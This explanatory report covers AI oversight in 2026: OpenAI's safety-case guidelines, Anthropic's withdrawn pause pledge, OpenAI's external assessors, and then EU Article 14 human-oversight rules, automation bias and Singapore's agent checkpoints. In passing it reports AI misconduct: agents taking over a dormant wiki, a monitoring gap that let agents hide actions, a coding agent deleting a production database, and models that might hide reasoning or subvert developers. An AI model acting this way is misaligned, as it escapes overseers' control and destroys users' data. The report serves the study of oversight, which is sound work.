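OpenAI's guidelines fill in some of the content. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, a developer should:

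- have agents and people check the training data for tasks that reward cheating;
- track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work;
- keep records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter;
- attack the isolated training environment with versions of the model being trained.

The guidelines also advise against letting automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If the graders penalised bad thoughts, the model could learn to hide them, and the monitors that read its reasoning would become much less useful.

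OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. It calls such safety cases "an aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by the public. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

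Another, older objection is that a company that wants to proceed will write a case for proceeding. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the crash. The people who compiled the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. A laboratory that has trained many models without disaster could easily make the same assumption.

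The claims in a safety case may also depend on each other. Apollo Research, the firm that tested Claude Code's classifier, is examining four claims about OpenAI's models: that training didn't encourage them to subvert their developers' intentions, that hard testing doesn't bring out such behaviour, that they haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If the last claim is false, the tests and the internal records could also have missed subversion, so clean results from both would be weak evidence against it.

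### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

It used to be common for AI companies to promise to stop developing and deploying models if safeguards fell short. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares three company policies that all set conditions for doing so. Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

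The February 2026 policy dropped that commitment. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that a careful developer who pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead, which could leave the world less safe. On this view, a pause makes sense only if the other developers also pause or the company is far enough ahead.

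Chris Painter of METR told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold at least forces a decision when a model reaches it. Another objection is that Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The condition for a pause may seldom be met when several laboratories are close together, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

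OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the provision narrower than Anthropic's exception, and the public announcement lets critics respond.

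The companies' positions are closer in practice than their documents suggest. When OpenAI paused in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the whole field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan for slowing development. Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported it, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continued rapid development, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Amodei's plan is consistent with the February reasoning, since it asks competitors to slow down together.

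OpenAI released Astra within weeks of stopping, which is some evidence that a laboratory can manage a short pause on its own. This doesn't settle the argument about a long one. A laboratory that had to stop for a year to solve a hard problem would face the choice Anthropic describes, and none of the 2026 pauses came close to that.

### Outside reviewers

If a company writes the rules, collects the evidence and makes the decision, an outside reviewer can check at least some of that work. On 12 September Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

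| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems as their task requires. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

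Critics objected mainly to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, added that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

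The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems fair, since an employee, unlike the assessors, can talk to a colleague without telling the company first. The restriction is also badly placed, because the people most likely to know that a test was rushed or a result left out are those who worked on it, and they would need to speak without their managers listening.

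There is already some evidence that outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a laboratory's safeguards. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's own review had apparently not closed these gaps, which matter because a release or training decision that depends on monitoring is only as reliable as the monitoring's coverage.

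OpenAI has also been slow to volunteer unfavourable information. Reuters found that its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that officials who knew chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Since September, staff have passed such cases to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An assessor who sees only the cases those leaders choose to investigate would have missed the wiki takeover.

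OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and OpenAI presents its four assessors as partly fulfilling it. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dislikes an auditor's findings can narrow the next auditor's task or end the arrangement, and the only penalty would be damage to its reputation.

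California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an independent audit. In the document it wrote to comply with that act and with the EU's code of practice for AI models, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, and the advisory group doesn't have to wait for that input.

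In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these claims at trial. Courts may examine what auditors did not, because litigants can obtain internal messages that the embedded assessors can't see, but only after the release decisions at issue have been made.

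## The EU's legal duty of human oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how people review a release, but European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers. An agent that cleans up a company's customer database would normally not be high-risk, however much damage it could do. Penda's AI Consult would probably be high-risk as a medical device if a European clinic used it.

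A company can't avoid the duty by adding a person to the process. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission (2026), human involvement doesn't affect how a system is classified. The reason, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, is that it doesn't change what the system is for. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add someone who just clicks "approve".

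### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells an employer a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Before the sale, the provider must identify oversight measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. It can build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as an employer never reading the low-ranked applications.

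The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Most of the cases below fall outside the Act, but they show how each ability can fail.

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | A case where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Volvo's drivers learned that the car would miss objects but still expected it to deal with one |
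| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | People followed 64% of an AI's wrong choices of ingredient |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Citigroup's trader took a placeholder calculation for the value of the order |
| 4(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | PocketOS could not undo its agent's deletion without Railway's help |
| 4(e) | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Waymo cars that waited at dark traffic lights added to the congestion |

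Clause 4(b) requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, and awareness seems to reduce only one of the two kinds of error that the bias causes. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about the bias before a simulated flying task. The training made them less likely to follow wrong instructions from an automated aid, but no better at noticing problems that the aid had failed to report. An overseer of the applicant-ranking tool risks the second kind of error whenever the tool puts a good candidate at the bottom of the list.

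Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, comes closer to calling for the locks that would have stopped Replit's agent. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the provider should, where appropriate, build in operational constraints that the system cannot override. But the recital only helps courts interpret Article 14, and "where appropriate" gives the provider a lot of discretion.

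As worded in May 2026, the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, even when used according to the instructions. The article sets no limit on how many cases one person may review in a day. A regulator could perhaps treat an impossible workload as a lack of "support", but the text doesn't settle this.

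### Two people for one biometric match

Article 14 has one rule that requires human approval before a deployer acts on a system's output. It applies to remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people, usually from a distance, by comparing a face, voice or other feature with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

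The rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Suspects keep some protection. When police search recorded material, Article 26 bars them from taking a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone. They also generally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority within 48 hours, though not for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts.

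Two signatures give two independent judgements only if the second person can reach a different answer. Recital 73 allows one of the two signers to be the person operating the system. It also says that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic log entries of the separate verifications could be enough. Those entries can prove that two people clicked, but not that the second did so without seeing the first one's answer.

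Suppose, with invented figures, that each verifier accepts 20% of wrong matches. If their errors were independent, they would both accept the same 4% of wrong matches. But suppose that one wrong match in ten shows someone so similar to the wanted person that everybody accepts it. Each verifier still accepts 20% overall, but they both accept the same 11% or so. The second verifier catches less than half of the errors that the first one misses, instead of four fifths.

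The software makes lookalikes more common, because it searches a large database for the most similar face. The FBI had this problem with fingerprints in 2004. After the train bombings in Madrid, a computer search of its database returned 20 candidates for a print found on a bag of detonators. An examiner matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two colleagues confirmed the match. Spanish police had told the FBI that they disagreed, but the FBI arrested him, and an expert appointed by the court also confirmed the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police identified another man. The inspector general of the US Justice Department found that the FBI's verifiers had known that a colleague had declared a match.

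That is one case, chosen because it went wrong, but an experiment suggests the same weakness. Skitka and colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone, and found that the crews were just as likely to follow wrong automated directives and to miss events that the aid didn't report.

A better rule would hide the first verifier's answer from the second and give the second verifier other photographs of the same person. A second camera view might have helped Waymo's assistant in Austin in the same way. A deployer could also mix in some matches known to be wrong and record how often each verifier accepts them, alone and with a partner. Article 14 requires none of this, though the word "separately" could be read to require hiding the first answer.

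### The timetable and the missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

| Systems | Start date |
|---|---|
| High-risk by use, such as hiring, credit, policing and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under existing EU product law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
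| Systems already on the market before their start date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The third row means that an employer could keep using a hiring tool from 2026 for years without the provider having to meet Article 14, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. This also gives providers a reason to launch early.

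The lawmakers said they postponed the original dates because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisors. The new dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

The standards matter because Article 14 never defines "effectively". European standards bodies are writing specifications that turn such words into technical requirements. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities must then prove that a provider does not comply.

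The oversight standard is still a draft, which the German standards body, DIN, published in August 2026 and opened for comments until 7 October. The contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes sections on reaction times, overload, testing for automation bias, and the independence of people who review biometric matches. These are the right subjects, and the last one suggests that the drafters don't expect sign-off by two people to be enough. By early December the Commission had published a reference to one standard under the Act, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

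Outsiders have few ways to follow this work. In November the EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the standards bodies develop these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission has promised non-binding guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already offers a guideline on Article 14.

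*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists and experiments with real overseers. Checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight works. Experiments would show this, but they cost far more, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance with the surgical checklist, but deaths did not reliably fall, which is a reason to pay for some experiments.

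### Whether people can do the job

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules like Article 14 wrongly assume people can perform the oversight assigned to them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Research on decisions made with algorithms shows that people struggle to judge how good a prediction is, often override good advice, and can introduce their own biases.

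His second claim is that policies promising that a person will catch an algorithm's errors give false reassurance and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Under such a policy, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the person as the safeguard.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all for that decision and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could not proceed without their approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, much as a safety case puts it on the developer. The review is the weak point, because a council under pressure to cut costs could approve a poor justification, and few councils have anyone who can assess an experiment.

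Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) accept much of the evidence but draw different conclusions. In *Humans in the Loop*, they argue that people do more in these systems than correct errors. An official may be there to give reasons, treat an applicant with dignity or take responsibility, and someone who rarely catches a mistake can still do those things. They want lawmakers to specify which role the person should play and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. Article 14 names the risks that oversight should reduce but gives little guidance on how to reduce them.

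Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to account for this. His principles include collective decisions, limited terms for overseers, and duties to justify decisions and make them open to challenge. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, which Jarmak uses for software gates, also answer Green, because they imply that oversight can work when the conditions are met and fails when they are not.

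I think Green's "unable" is too strong as a general claim. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, and clinicians at Penda made fewer errors once the alerts worked and the coaching had begun. But he is still right to demand evidence before adoption, because both examples show how much depends on the design.

An experiment by the European Commission's research service further supports his argument. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received advice from a generic AI that discriminated, others from an AI programmed to be fair.

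The overseers were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still influenced them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The participants were professionals doing a version of their own work, so their results are harder to dismiss than results from online workers. They were still in an experiment, though, with no real applicants to answer to. Part of the problem is also that an overseer who handles one application at a time can't see discrimination, however alert they are. One rejected woman may have been the weaker candidate, and discrimination shows up only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. A monthly comparison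 of acceptance rates by gender and nationality would reveal it much more easily, and someone needs the power to stop the system when the rates diverge.

### Who takes the blame

An overseer who can't prevent an error may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas the nearest human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame, despite having had limited control over it.

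One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Accounts emphasised the operators' errors, but a control panel light had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. A more recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The concept doesn't imply that operators are innocent, and investigators found that this driver had been looking at a phone. But Uber's system relied on one person to watch a mostly competent machine for hours, a task Bainbridge had described as nearly impossible 35 years earlier.

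Amazon's explanation of the Kiro incident as "user error" fits the pattern too. More parties can pass the blame along when AI agents are involved. Bengio and colleagues describe responsibility for managing agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. The data deletion at PocketOS involved a model, a coding tool, a hosting company and a customer's token.

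Article 14 guards against this to some extent, because its duties fall on the provider and, through Article 26, on the deployer. The overseer has no separate duty under either article, but an employer can still discipline the person named in the log. Two-person verification puts two names in the log, and if the second verifier only confirmed the first's decision, the rule has added another person to blame without adding much protection. Jarmak advises engineers to assign responsibility only where control exists. For biometric matches, that would mean giving verifiers enough time, the original images and a real option to reject before holding them accountable for a wrong answer.

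### Singapore's risk-based checkpoints

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. Under the framework, companies should first limit what an agent can do, for example by restricting its tools and access to data. They should then define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions, chiefly before high-stakes or irreversible ones, and check regularly that this oversight still works.

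The EU's duty of human oversight depends on the purpose of the whole system, while Singapore's framework bases checkpoints on the individual action. Article 14 would not have applied to the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database, because a coding agent for a car rental platform isn't high-risk under the AI Act. The deletion is, however, a clear example of the irreversible actions for which Singapore recommends a checkpoint. The EU's approach is better suited to catching harm from an applicant-ranking tool, which may treat thousands of people unfairly without ever taking an irreversible step. Singapore's framework is voluntary, so PocketOS and its suppliers would not have been fined for ignoring it.

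The country's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has more influence over the firms it supervises. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions, which also cover agents. A bank would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter controls, including human oversight. This lets a bank focus its reviewers' attention where an error would do the most harm, in line with Turan's model. But the bank does the rating itself. If it counted a person's review as reducing its reliance on the AI, a reviewer who approves everything could lower the rating and loosen the controls. The Commission's draft guidelines close this loophole for high-risk systems in the EU.
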